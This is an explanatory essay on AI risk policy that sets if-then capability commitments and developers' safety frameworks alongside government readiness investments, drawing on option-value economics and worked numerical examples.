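# If-then commitments and readiness investments: policies for learning about AI risk before acting on it

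## What it means to learn first and act later

A learn-then-act policy is a way of handling a risk that nobody can yet measure well. A government or company that follows one holds off on costly restrictions until it has better evidence, while making sure it can still impose them later. In AI policy, the restrictions are mostly limits on training or releasing the most capable models. The evidence is mostly about what those models can do, such as whether one could guide an amateur through making a pathogen or break into a power company's network on its own.

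If a government restricts AI early and the danger turns out not to exist, people lose medicines, software and scientific results for nothing. If it restricts AI too late, the harm may be irreversible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which draws on more than 100 experts, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early risk "entrenching ineffective interventions", while those who wait for conclusive data leave society exposed. The report attributes much of the problem to AI changing faster than law. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into force. Evidence about risk also arrives slowly, and some of it stays inside the companies, which often do not publish the safety problems they find during development. The report makes no policy recommendations,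 so it does not say whether governments should act early or wait.

Compute is the computing power, chiefly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains them. Few companies do, because building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Evaluators may give it exam questions, for example, or software to attack in a closed environment. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which someone has agreed to act.

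### Promises and preparations

An if-then commitment is a promise or rule that if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, or development or deployment waits. The trigger is the observed result that sets off the response. In a typical example from Bengio and colleagues, a developer commits to adding stronger security, controls on deployment and real-time monitoring if it finds that a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk, has developed the format into a general framework. Many frontier developers have written such commitments into their safety frameworks, which are their published policies on how they test for severe risks and what they will do about them.

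An if-then commitment can take effect without proof that a model is dangerous. In 2025 several developers announced that they could not rule out that a new model had crossed a threshold, and applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. This is sensible when tests are imprecise, but it means that some models will get the heavier safeguards without posing the danger they guard against.

Readiness investments are the other half of a learn-then-act policy. They are the money, staff, laws or technology that a government or company puts in place before the evidence is in, so that it can respond quickly later. Examples include a public institute with people who can test frontier models, a legal duty on developers to report incidents, and a technical means of finding out what a data centre is running. Some advocates of building such capacity across government call their programme "radical optionality".

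If-then commitments and readiness investments each achieve little without the other. Suppose a state has an excellent rule that training must stop at a given threshold, but no inspectors, no access to the test results and no legal power to stop anything. When the threshold is reached, officials will be hiring staff and drafting laws when they should be acting. A well-staffed agency with wide powers but no agreed trigger will also be slow, because its officials will spend months arguing with the developer about whether an alarming test result justifies action. Response time includes the time to decide, which a commitment shortens, and the time to carry out the decision, which readiness shortens. It has to fit within the warning time, the interval between the trigger being met and the dangerous capability arriving.

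### Option value, and why irreversibility cuts both ways

The economic case for waiting rests on option value, the value of being able to decide later with better information. The idea goes back to two papers published in 1974. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked when a planner should develop a piece of wild land whose future value as wilderness is uncertain. Development is permanent, whereas preserved land can still be developed later, when the planner knows more. They showed that even a risk-neutral planner should count an extra cost against development, because it gives up the chance to use that later information. Claude Henry reached a similar result, which he called the irreversibility effect. He found that a decision-maker who replaces an uncertain future with its average will choose the irreversible option too often.

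Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied this reasoning to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*, calling it real options. Their simplest example is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 today, and next year the price will move permanently to either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At a 10% interest rate, building today has an expected net value of $600, but waiting a year and building only if the price rises has an expected net value of $773. The right to wait is worth the difference of $173, all of which comes from not building the factory if the price falls.

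The argument seems at first to favour restraint with AI, because a catastrophe is irreversible and so are some ordinary business decisions. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall them. Firms that rebuild their work around a technology find it hard to go back.

Restrictions can be just as hard to undo. An agency has staff and a budget to defend, and a rule that made sense for one generation of systems may outlast it. Bengio and colleagues mention rules that set duties according to the compute used in training. Developers have since learned to improve a model's abilities by using more compute while it answers questions, which may undercut thresholds based only on training. Even the prospect of a rule can change what people build. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024)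 cites work by Galasso and Luo on medical implants, where patenting fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability. Repealing a law does not recover the years of research lost to it, and some critics of AI bills use this point to make their own real-options argument.

So option value counts against whichever step is harder to reverse, and it counts more heavily the more one expects to learn. Option value alone does not settle whether to permit or restrict, because in AI the step that is harder to reverse varies from case to case. Releasing the weights of a model that may be able to design pathogens forecloses a great deal, while a reporting duty that expires after three years forecloses little.

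### What there is to learn, and where

All of this depends on information arriving. In the widget case, it arrives after a year without any effort. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) make a similar assumption about technologies such as generative AI. In their model, society learns about the risks as time passes, and adoption may be hard to undo. The best path of adoption is gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the damages are large and proportional to the technology's productivity, a higher growth rate calls for slower adoption, because the more powerful the technology becomes, the more society stands to lose if it spreads before the harm is discovered. Firms that do not bear all of the damage will not follow this path on their own. In the model, a single rule for every sector helps but does not generally restore the best outcome.

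Gans objects to the assumption about learning. He starts from the open letter that called on AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asks what anyone would learn during the pause. His model has two periods. Each unit of AI adoption brings a benefit *b*. The planner assigns probability *µ* to AI being harmful, in which case each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Under what Gans calls lab learning, which is how he reads Acemoglu and Lensman, researchers discover a real harm with a fixed probability, however little AI is in use. Under learning by doing, the chance of discovering it equals the rate of adoption, so the planner can't find out whether AI is harmful without adopting some of it.

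The table gives his first-period results relative to a planner who cannot learn. Here, an optimist is someone who would adopt on present beliefs (*b* greater than *µd*), and a pessimist is someone who would not.

| How the planner learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By deploying | Adopt faster | Optimist slows down; pessimist may speed up |
| In the lab | No change | Optimist slows down; pessimist does not change |

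Numbers make the top left cell easier to see. Take a benefit of 1, a damage of 10, a 15% chance that the harm is real, and a next period that counts for 0.9 of this one (the figures are illustrative). Deploying everywhere now has an expected payoff of 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. But it also settles the question, and with 85% probability the planner goes on to collect a benefit of 1 next period, worth 0.765 today. The total is +0.265, so even a planner who expects to lose in the first round should deploy. This stops being true when *µ* goes above (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*), where *δ* is the 0.9, which gives about 17%. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in that denominator; his own payoff expression gives a plus.)

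The same figures can be used to assess the alternative, in which the planner waits one period and relies on the lab. If the lab's chance of catching a real harm is below 37%, a clean result is too weak to change a pessimist's mind, so waiting achieves nothing. If the chance is above about 59%, waiting for the lab is better than deploying now. Whether delay is wise therefore depends on how good the tests are, and the case for waiting rests partly on spending money to improve them.

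There is evidence that some harms stay hidden until people use a system. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models tuned to sound warm. The warm versions made errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice 10 to 30 percentage points more often, yet scored about the same on standard benchmarks. In a medical setting, models with strong benchmark results gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. Gans argues more generally that a laboratory can find the direct effects of a system but will miss what happens once people adjust to it, as when students change how they study.

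However, Gans has in mind job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he largely sets aside the catastrophic risks that people associate with much more general systems. This limit matters a great deal for the policies discussed here, because the planner in his model learns by accepting one period of damage and then stopping. That is reasonable when the first harm is small, but useless when the first clear signal is the catastrophe itself. For such risks, the learning has to come from tests or milder incidents.

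Developers and governments can combine the two. A developer can release a model in stages, starting with a few users, through an online service that it can switch off. This keeps the deployment reversible while the developer learns. Governments can collect the resulting evidence, and China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to put in place measures that produce it, such as incident reporting and safety disclosures. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI researchers say policymakers can support research by providing reporting infrastructure for frontier developers. A state that postpones restrictions and also declines to collect this information delays action without learning from the delay.

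Gans also treats preparation as insurance. Spending on cybersecurity, or on institutions that let officials react faster, lowers the damage *d* if the harm turns out to be real. He finds that this partly replaces learning by doing, because the less damage a harm would do, the less it is worth rushing deployment to find out about it. He adds that preparation includes having alternative designs available. If every laboratory has spent a decade on one design and it proves harmful, a regulator has no good alternative to steer them towards, so Gans favours public money for designs that the market neglects.

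### When the damage shows only after a delay

In Gans's model, if AI is deployed everywhere and is harmful, the planner sees the harm by the end of the period. Many real dangers take longer to appear, so a year without visible harm is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (*Review of Economic Studies*), Liski and Salanié (2026) work out what a planner should do when harm is delayed. They apply their analysis to pandemics and climate change and do not discuss AI.

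In Liski and Salanié's model, a planner controls a quantity such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere or the number of infected people. There may be a threshold at some unknown point above the present level. Crossing it triggers a catastrophe, which occurs after a random delay, and the planner doesn't know it has been triggered until it occurs. Liski and Salanié compare this to a skater on thinning ice. After the first crack the skater can still turn back, and the damage depends on how far from the shore the ice finally breaks.

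Their central quantity is the "legacy of the past", the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that nothing has happened so far. It equals 1 − (1 − *F*)/*p*, where *F* is the prior probability that the threshold lies below the highest level yet tried and *p* is the prior probability of getting this far without a catastrophe. Suppose, again as an illustration, that one step carried a 10% chance of crossing the threshold and that the delay averages five years. The legacy falls only to 8.3% after one year without a catastrophe, and to 3.9% after five. It falls only if the planner stops taking new steps. If AI risks have this structure, a developer that releases a stronger model every few months takes each new step long before enough time has passed to show that the last one was safe, so its clean record is weak evidence of safety.

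Liski and Salanié find that a higher legacy justifies more experimentation when pulling back would do little to limit the damage, because the loss is probably coming anyway and the planner may as well enjoy the benefits until then. They call this fatalism. When pulling back would limit the damage, a higher legacy calls for more caution. Experimentation can stop and later resume, as in their pandemic simulation, where the planner imposes a strict lockdown at once, relaxes it as months pass without incident, and eventually lets infections return to their starting level.

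This gives readiness investments a second purpose. A government that could do nothing about a dangerous model already in use is in the fatalist's position, with little to gain from restraint. If it can get such a model withdrawn, or has hardened the likely targets, restraint has some value again. The delay also explains why if-then commitments use capabilities as triggers. A capability test looks for signs of danger before harm occurs, so the response can start earlier than under a rule that waits for observed harm.

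### A worked example

The following figures are invented only to show how the parts fit together. There is a 5% chance that a coming generation of AI models is dangerous. If it is, and nobody stops it, the loss is 1,000. Restricting it forgoes benefits worth 30. Being ready to restrict it later costs 2, and there is a 10% chance that the trigger fires on models that are safe. If the danger is real, a late response succeeds with probability *q*.

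Never acting has an expected cost of 0.05 × 1,000 = 50. Acting now costs 30. Learning first costs

2 + 0.05 × (30*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*)) + 0.95 × 0.1 × 30.

The first term covers readiness. The second covers the dangerous case, in which society loses 30 if the response works and 1,000 if it fails. The third covers losses from false alarms. At *q* = 0.9 the total is 11.2, far lower than for either alternative. At *q* = 0.5 it is 30.6, slightly higher than for acting now.

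So the outcome depends almost entirely on *q*, the chance that the warning comes in time, whoever made the commitment honours it, and the response works. Each step matters only if the one before it succeeded, so *q* is found by multiplying the chances of each step succeeding, given that the earlier ones did.

| Chance that each link holds | *q* | Expected cost of learning first |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.857 | 13.3 |
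| 90% | 0.729 | 19.5 |
| 80% | 0.512 | 30.0 |
| 70% | 0.343 | 38.2 |

If each link has an 80% chance of holding, which most people would call quite good, *q* is 0.512 and waiting is worth no more than acting now. The table also shows that raising just one link from 80% to 90% saves 3.1, more than the whole readiness budget. The earlier case of waiting without learning arises when the test fires no more often for dangerous models than for safe ones. The first link then holds 10% of the time, and with the other two at 80%, learning first costs 51.7, more than never acting at all.

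The result also depends on the 5% probability of danger, the number people disagree about most. With *q* at 0.9, learning first is the best policy for any probability between about 0.6% and 20%, a range wide enough to include people with very different views. If weak links in the policy lower *q* to 0.512, the range shrinks to between 1% and 5%.

The example makes many simplifications, and they do not all favour the same policy. It assumes that acting now is certain to work, which biases the comparison towards early restriction. It also assumes that nobody lifts an early restriction when good news arrives, which biases the comparison the other way unless regulation is as hard to repeal as its critics fear. It sets the cost of a late restriction at 30, the same as an early one, although firms and users may by then depend on the technology. Finally, it includes only one danger and one decision.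 In reality there would be a series of models and alarms, and people who have experienced several false alarms may not act on the next one.

The loss is the least secure figure, because nobody knows how to put a number on a catastrophe that might kill a large part of humanity. The result is also sensitive to the size of the loss. With a loss of 10,000 instead of 1,000, learning first beats acting now only if *q* is above 95%, which requires a chance of about 98.4% at every link.

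## The case for triggers set in advance

Supporters of if-then commitments want companies and governments to decide how they will respond to a dangerous test result before any company has a finished product at stake. Holden Karnofsky made their case most fully in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

Karnofsky did not invent the phrase or the practice. He worked on company policies of this kind in 2023 with METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues urged companies to make "if-then" commitments until regulation was ready. Karnofsky also has a financial interest in the subject. In a second Carnegie paper, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic,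 one of the companies whose policies he discusses, and has a stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

### One commitment, step by step

Karnofsky's main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. He worries about a model that could stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and diagnosing problems from photographs, so that many more people could make such a weapon. His trigger, which he calls a tripwire, is a model that would give a malicious novice a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In his notes, the novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a substantial chance might mean more than 10%.

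Once a model reaches the trigger, its developer may offer it only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting this advice, and must store it so that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights. Blocking the advice is difficult because users can often get round a model's refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Secure storage matters because anyone who holds the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model, or even store it, until it can. This probably means pausing development when tests show that the trigger is close.

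It is harder to find out whether a model has reached the trigger than to define it. Karnofsky starts from an ideal experiment that nobody could run. Researchers would give novices basic equipment and the model, tell them to build and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Apart from the obvious danger, this would be slow and expensive. Suppose the researchers wanted to rule out a 10% success rate with 95% confidence. They would need 29 independent attempts without a single success, which at $50,000 each comes to about $1.5 million, before counting the control group. (The calculation is only illustrative.)

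Cheaper experiments can approximate this one. Novices can attempt the hardest laboratory steps with a harmless stand-in, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people. Researchers can also have a human expert advise novices over a chat channel in place of the model. This shows where advice helps most, though it does not measure any AI model, and researchers can use the transcripts to write questions for automated tests. If even a human expert can't talk a novice through the work, the threat may be overrated. The cheapest tests are sets of questions about chemistry and biology, which developers mostly relied on in 2024.

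Answering such question sets is easier than guiding someone through making a weapon, so a model that does badly has probably not reached the trigger, but doing well doesn't show that a model is dangerous. In his second paper, Karnofsky therefore adds "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. In one of them, the model would have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. If it succeeds, no practical test is left that could show it lacks the dangerous ability, and he thinks the developer should then act as though it may well have it.

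A test can also understate what a model can do, because better prompts, further training or extra tools may bring out more. Developers allow for this by setting the trigger below the level they consider dangerous, leaving a buffer. In its first policy, Anthropic planned to test whenever effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power, had grown fourfold, and it aimed for a sixfold buffer. If a model falls just short of the trigger at one test, by the next it will have at most two-thirds of the effective compute at which Anthropic expects danger. This works only if dangerous abilities grow fairly smoothly, but Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warn that unforeseen ones appear as developers scale up their systems. A larger buffer gives more protection but also holds back more safe models.

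The last part is the escape clause, which is there because the world may be no safer if a careful developer stops while a careless one carries on. Karnofsky suggests that a company could stop keeping its commitments if someone who does not keep them is close to building more capable models. This short version would let a company drop its commitments merely because it was about to lose its lead. The longer METR wording he quotes is stricter. The company must have strong reason to think others are pressing ahead with comparably dangerous models, and must have exhausted other ways of reducing the risk. It must then tell its staff, its board and the state that its own scaling is no longer safe, and work with governments towards limits that would bind it too.

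### What agreeing early achieves

Karnofsky's main argument is the political one that people who expect dangerous models next year and people who think they will never arrive can both accept a rule that applies only if such a model appears. METR made the same case in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), addressing both those who wanted a moratorium and those who thought it was too early to worry.

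In the previous section's worked example, a sceptic who is certain that the coming models are safe expects to lose 2 on readiness and 3 on false alarms (a 10% chance of losing 30). The total of 5 is much less than the 30 they would lose under immediate restriction. Since false alarms account for more than half of the expected loss, the sceptic's consent depends on tests that rarely trigger by mistake, and METR admitted that nobody could be sure of building such tests. A vague trigger would also only postpone the dispute until the result is in, because two people may agree that a model able to arm terrorists needs strong safeguards yet disagree about whether a particular result shows that ability.

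Karnofsky hopes the format will also help with the dispute over open models, whose developers publish the weights. A developer could promise not to publish a model that reaches the trigger, and people could then argue about where to set the trigger instead of whether openness is good. Because open models have large benefits, including for safety research, he does not say that such a promise would always be worth making.

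A trigger also gives people a definite goal. Test designers know what they have to detect, and managers can estimate when a model will reach the threshold and work back from that date to decide how many security engineers to hire. Anthropic reported that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of finishing the next level of safeguards in time. Karnofsky expects developers to compete on safeguards if they cannot release their best models without them.

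Karnofsky also sees voluntary commitments as practice for regulation. Companies would find out which tests and safeguards are workable, and standards bodies and outside auditors would build on those findings. Legislators could then turn the proven parts into law, perhaps within about two years. He still made this argument in 2025, after joining Anthropic, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*.

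In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) defends if-then commitments while admitting that they are rough. He compares them to a minimum viable product, the crude first version that a software company releases to learn from its users. Nuclear regulators can estimate the probability of damage to a reactor core because they study a limited and well-understood set of failures. Nobody has comparable records for AI, and risk management might take decades to mature. When critics call the commitments vague, Karnofsky answers that the likely alternative is to do almost nothing until the risks are much clearer. He would rather they asked how often a company revises its policy and whether it resolves the open questions it has listed.

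That is a good defence of a first version, but a weaker defence of a third or fourth. The number of revisions is also a poor measure of progress, because a company can revise a promise to loosen it. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, and in the February 2026 version Anthropic weakened its original pledge to pause.

### Where the format does not work

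Karnofsky concedes that voluntary promises probably won't stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. As a given level of capability becomes cheaper to build, more developers will reach it, and they will be less likely to all follow the same rules. In the long run he wants governments to regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves, probably with international coordination.

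He also accepts that nobody will ever be able to prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because people may find new ways to improve the model years after its release. People who believe the danger is enormous and close are therefore unlikely to find any such commitment cautious enough. He warns that if dangerous abilities arrive within a few years, the commitments may not yet be good enough to contain them.

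If-then commitments are meant for catastrophes that a developer can prevent by acting beforehand. When damage builds up through many small incidents, Karnofsky thinks it may be better to watch for it and react. The commitments are therefore unsuited to much of what worries people about AI, including the job losses and misinformation that Gans had in mind. They also depend on guessing the right dangers. Karnofsky replies that some safeguards, such as strong security for model weights, would help against many threats, including ones that nobody has yet thought of.

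### Choosing which abilities to test for

A commitment that can halt a company's main product is expensive, so it should cover few abilities. Karnofsky's first criterion is a plausible account of how the ability would lead to harm. The harm must also be very large. He looked for a nontrivial chance of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of damage above $10 billion. The safeguards should be difficult to build, because a developer can adopt easy ones straight away without a conditional promise. Finally, the ability must be described precisely enough for someone to design a limit eval for it, and it must be one that might arrive fairly soon.

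He excludes fraud, for example, even though AI could help criminals commit it on a huge scale, because there would be far more time to adapt than in a pandemic. The first cases would lead banks to spend more on detection, perhaps using the same AI, and this could greatly reduce the potential for fraud before the losses became too large.

Six abilities remain on his list. Two are advising a novice on chemical and biological weapons and helping a moderately resourced state match what a team of top experts could do in that field in 2023. Two more are raising such a state's hacking to the level of the leading intelligence services and greatly speeding up the discovery of valuable software flaws. The others are making professional persuasion far cheaper per vote changed and automating AI research.

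Karnofsky thinks the case is stronger for some of the six than for others. Pandemics have cost trillions of dollars, whereas the NotPetya attack of 2017, his main reference point for software flaws, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. He thinks the best response to persuasion might be to allow it widely, since a ban would favour people willing to break it. Automated research is on the list partly because it could bring on the other dangers faster than anyone could prepare for them. He offers all this as a sketch, and when he wrote it nobody had published a detailed analysis of the damage any of these abilities might cause.

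### From a proposal to company policy

The format began as something a single company could adopt by itself. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September 2023. The company's *Responsible Capability Scaling* singled out its promise to pause scaling or delay release whenever its models outpaced its safety procedures. A week after the policy appeared, METR, then named ARC Evals, described what any such policy should contain. The developer should name the abilities it cannot yet handle safely, the protections it would need and the tests it will run. It should also be prepared to pause, and should let outsiders check that it follows the policy. Some readers worried that METR was offering such policies as a substitute for regulation or for an immediate global pause. A month later, METR edited the page to say that they were not a substitute for regulation.

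The British government recommended much the same approach in 2023, in *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. DeepMind's first framework listed dangerous capability levels but left the company to choose the safeguards case by case.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without safeguards, to explain how they chose those thresholds, and to say what they would do when a model reached one. "In the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. Each company was to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The commitments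 are voluntary, and the signatories may change their approach if they give public reasons.

The results are uneven. In the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), METR counted twenty signatories and twelve published frameworks. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories as having published nothing, including Mistral AI and all three Chinese signatories. This matters for a policy that depends on rivals making similar promises.

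The thresholds are also looser than Karnofsky's. Anthropic's covers a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and deploy such weapons, and OpenAI's covers "meaningful" help to novices. Neither company gives a figure like his 10%. Companies also differ over what they compare a model with. OpenAI measures help against the tools available in 2021, so competitors' later releases don't affect the result. Meta asks how far a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. Under that wording, a company could argue that its model adds nothing once a competitor's can do the same, so the threshold would rise as the industry advanced.

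*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores all twelve frameworks. The commitments were so vague that outsiders could hardly predict what a company would do, or judge afterwards whether it had kept its word. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would still score only 54%, but that is three times the median, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their competitors.

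### Who writes the trigger, and what sets it off

A company can write a trigger quickly, knows its own models, and can change the wording as it learns more. But it can also set the trigger high enough to suit itself, and its promise doesn't bind other companies. A legislature can bind every developer in its jurisdiction, but Karnofsky points out that every change to a law means a new political battle. He suggested that governments require companies to publish risk policies with certain features, such as outside audits, and leave the details to the companies. California and the European Union have since moved in this direction, with rules that have developers define their own thresholds.

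Bengio, Hinton and colleagues want states to go further and write policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain milestones, and relax if progress slows. They also want governments to be ready to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems. An automatic rule partly answers Karnofsky's objection, because the legislature debates the policy once, before any alarm. But legislators have to describe the milestone clearly enough that it still makes sense years later. A trigger shared between states would also reduce the fear of losing a race. At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to work on common thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

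Whoever writes the trigger also has to decide what should set it off. The main options are these.

| Trigger | Example | When it can fire | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A model guides amateurs through a safe equivalent of weapons work | During training or before release | Tests can miss the ability or exaggerate it |
| Compute | A training run exceeds a set amount of computing power | Before training starts | Only a rough guide to ability, and a worse one as methods improve |
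| Incident | Criminals use a model in a serious attack | After some harm | Too late if the first incident is the catastrophe |
| Forecast | A developer expects its next model to cross a threshold | Months ahead | Easy to dispute, and the developer usually has the best data |

Companies have combined different kinds of trigger. In its first framework, OpenAI promised tighter security if a model reached its "high" level of risk or if the company forecast that it would. Acting on a forecast gives engineers time to build protections before they are needed. Both OpenAI and Anthropic used compute to decide when to test, with OpenAI testing again after each doubling of effective compute. Compute works well for this because a developer can track it throughout training, and an unnecessary test costs much less than an unnecessary pause. Incidents are better triggers for the gradual harms that Karnofsky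 leaves out, because the early cases are small enough to learn from.

A developer could also base the trigger on estimated risk. *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, tentatively proposes thresholds expressed as yearly probabilities, calculated as if the model had no safeguards. If a company chose 0.01% a year for a very high level of risk, it would set the next level down a hundred times lower, at 0.0001%. Estimated risk is closer to what people care about than any test score, and it would let them compare AI with other dangerous industries. But no one has the accident records needed to estimate such small probabilities, whereas researchers can at least try to measure what a model can do.

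## The case for building government capacity before writing rules

Writing a trigger requires guessing which danger is coming. Governments could instead spend first on people, information and legal powers that would help against many dangers. Winter and Bullock (2026) make the fullest case for this in *Radical Optionality*. Both work at the Institute for Law & AI, which researches AI law and advises policymakers. They want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now while building the ability to regulate well later. They admit that keeping options open is a moderate aim, but the amount they would spend on it is radical.

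### Four assumptions

Winter and Bullock assume there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They also assume that nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what good or harm they will bring, or how best to handle them. They think a technology that powerful, with military as well as civilian uses, will eventually need some government oversight, and they assume that the institutions able to provide it take years to build.

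The argument depends mostly on the last assumption. A government has to recruit scarce experts, set up secure ways to test models and share the results, and draft powers that are both flexible and lawful. Winter and Bullock expect that a government that starts only when the danger is unmistakable will finish too late. They add that institutions are bad at recognising exponential trends. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency predicted that the growth of solar power would level off or fall, while the industry kept growing by roughly 25% a year.

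An unprepared government might also do too much. Winter and Bullock think a sudden scare could produce harsh and badly designed rules, and some people who are wary of regulation agree. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate*, Dean Ball discusses Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with extraordinary hacking abilities. He had long feared that once a catastrophic risk became visible, policymakers would panic and demand stricter rules than he thinks necessary. The risk of such an overreaction gives people who dislike regulation a reason to want a competent regulator.

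Winter and Bullock leave their first assumption to the wider debate about AI timelines and do not defend it. In an article for the newsletter AI Frontiers, Bullock (2026) relaxes it to "some possibility" within about 15 years. The case then depends less on a particular date than on how much is at stake.

### What each measure would make possible

Several of the measures would give officials better information. Under a transparency duty, a company publishes its safety policies and some facts about its models, so that academics and independent researchers can examine them. Under a reporting duty, it confidentially gives a government agency information that can include trade secrets and sensitive test results. California and New York have passed transparency laws, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI also contains reporting duties. Winter and Bullock propose adding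 audits later to check whether a company's policy is adequate and whether the company follows it, so that officials could base decisions on its conduct as well as its promises.

Whistleblower protection would help the government get information that AI companies keep to themselves. California protects employees who report lawbreaking, but releasing a dangerous model may not break any law. In Lawfare's *A Right to Warn*, Bullock explains that the technology has moved faster than the law, so nobody has yet had the chance to decide whether such conduct should be illegal. California's newer AI law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage those risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley would protect anyone at an AI company who tells the authorities about a "substantial and specific" danger to the public.

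Agencies also need secure ways to share this information, because an emergency may require expertise spread across several departments. The British and American testing institutes already share results and test some models together. Winter and Bullock want governments to assure companies that exchanging certain safety information does not breach competition law. That assurance would still be useful, since Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) treat the legal risk as unresolved in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*.

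If a government can run its own evaluations, it does not have to take the developer's word for what a model can do. In the United States, Winter and Bullock would first give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal testing body, a basis in law, more money and a wider remit. They would also subsidise independent testers such as METR.

Winter and Bullock consider hiring the most important factor in building government capacity. They argue that a government should employ more experts than its present duties require, so that it has people to spare in a crisis. The United States could add a "reserve corps" of industry specialists to call in at short notice, while the EU could hire faster and resist pressure to balance its staff by nationality. Hiring was also central to their discussion of the essay with Alan Rozenshtein (Rozenshtein, Winter and Bullock 2026, *Scaling Laws,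 Radical Optionality*). They criticize Europe's precautionary approach partly because it risks producing rules without the expertise to enforce them.

The remaining measures protect options that governments have now but could lose. A company that finds a dangerous ability in a model can delay its release, but the delay achieves little if a foreign state has already stolen the weights. Winter and Bullock therefore want detailed federal security standards. These would be voluntary, though the government could require them of companies that receive its grants and contracts.

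They also want agencies rather than legislatures to define which models count as "frontier" models, because an agency can revise a definition faster than a legislature can amend a law. The cost threshold in California's SB 1047, for example, became outdated. The EU's AI Act lets regulators update much of it, but not the decision to regulate models rather than the companies that make them. As a result, it is often unclear whether a modified model counts as a new one.

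In 2025 Congress considered pre-empting state AI laws by barring states from enforcing most of them for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. Winter and Bullock opposed the ban because Congress passes few laws (27 in 2023), so it would probably neither repeal the ban nor soon pass federal rules to fill the gap. They expect Congress to override some state laws eventually, but want it to settle on a federal approach first. Their reasoning applies Arrow and Fisher's argument about wild land to legislation, where the ban is the step that is hard to reverse.

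### How strong is the cost argument?

Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies, leaving taxpayers to bear nearly all the cost. Their claim is most convincing for reporting requirements. They estimate that a federal reporting rule, since abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. But such a light requirement may achieve little, because a quarterly report could reach officials after the company has released the model it describes.

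The claim is least convincing for security. Protecting model weights from a foreign intelligence service takes many skilled engineers, whoever writes the standard. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), its announcement of the essay, LawAI accepts that some safety measures hold back innovation. It claims only that others do not, and a demanding security standard may not be one of them.

Winter and Bullock would spend public money almost without limit. They argue that even if a measure has a 95% chance of being wasted, a 5% chance of improving the outcome would justify the cost "a thousand times over". One test of this is the worked example from the opening section, in which the chance of danger is 5% and a successful response to it saves 970 (1,000 less the 30 that restriction costs). Each percentage point added to *q*, the response's chance of success, is therefore worth 0.485, so readiness costing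 2 pays for itself if it raises *q* by about 4 points.

"95% wasted" could mean that the money is wasted only because the danger never appears, or that the measure may fail even when the danger is real. The example already allows for the first possibility, so adding 4 points to *q* is enough. In the second, a measure with only a 1 in 20 chance of working must add 82 points to *q* when it does work, which is hardly possible for a single measure.

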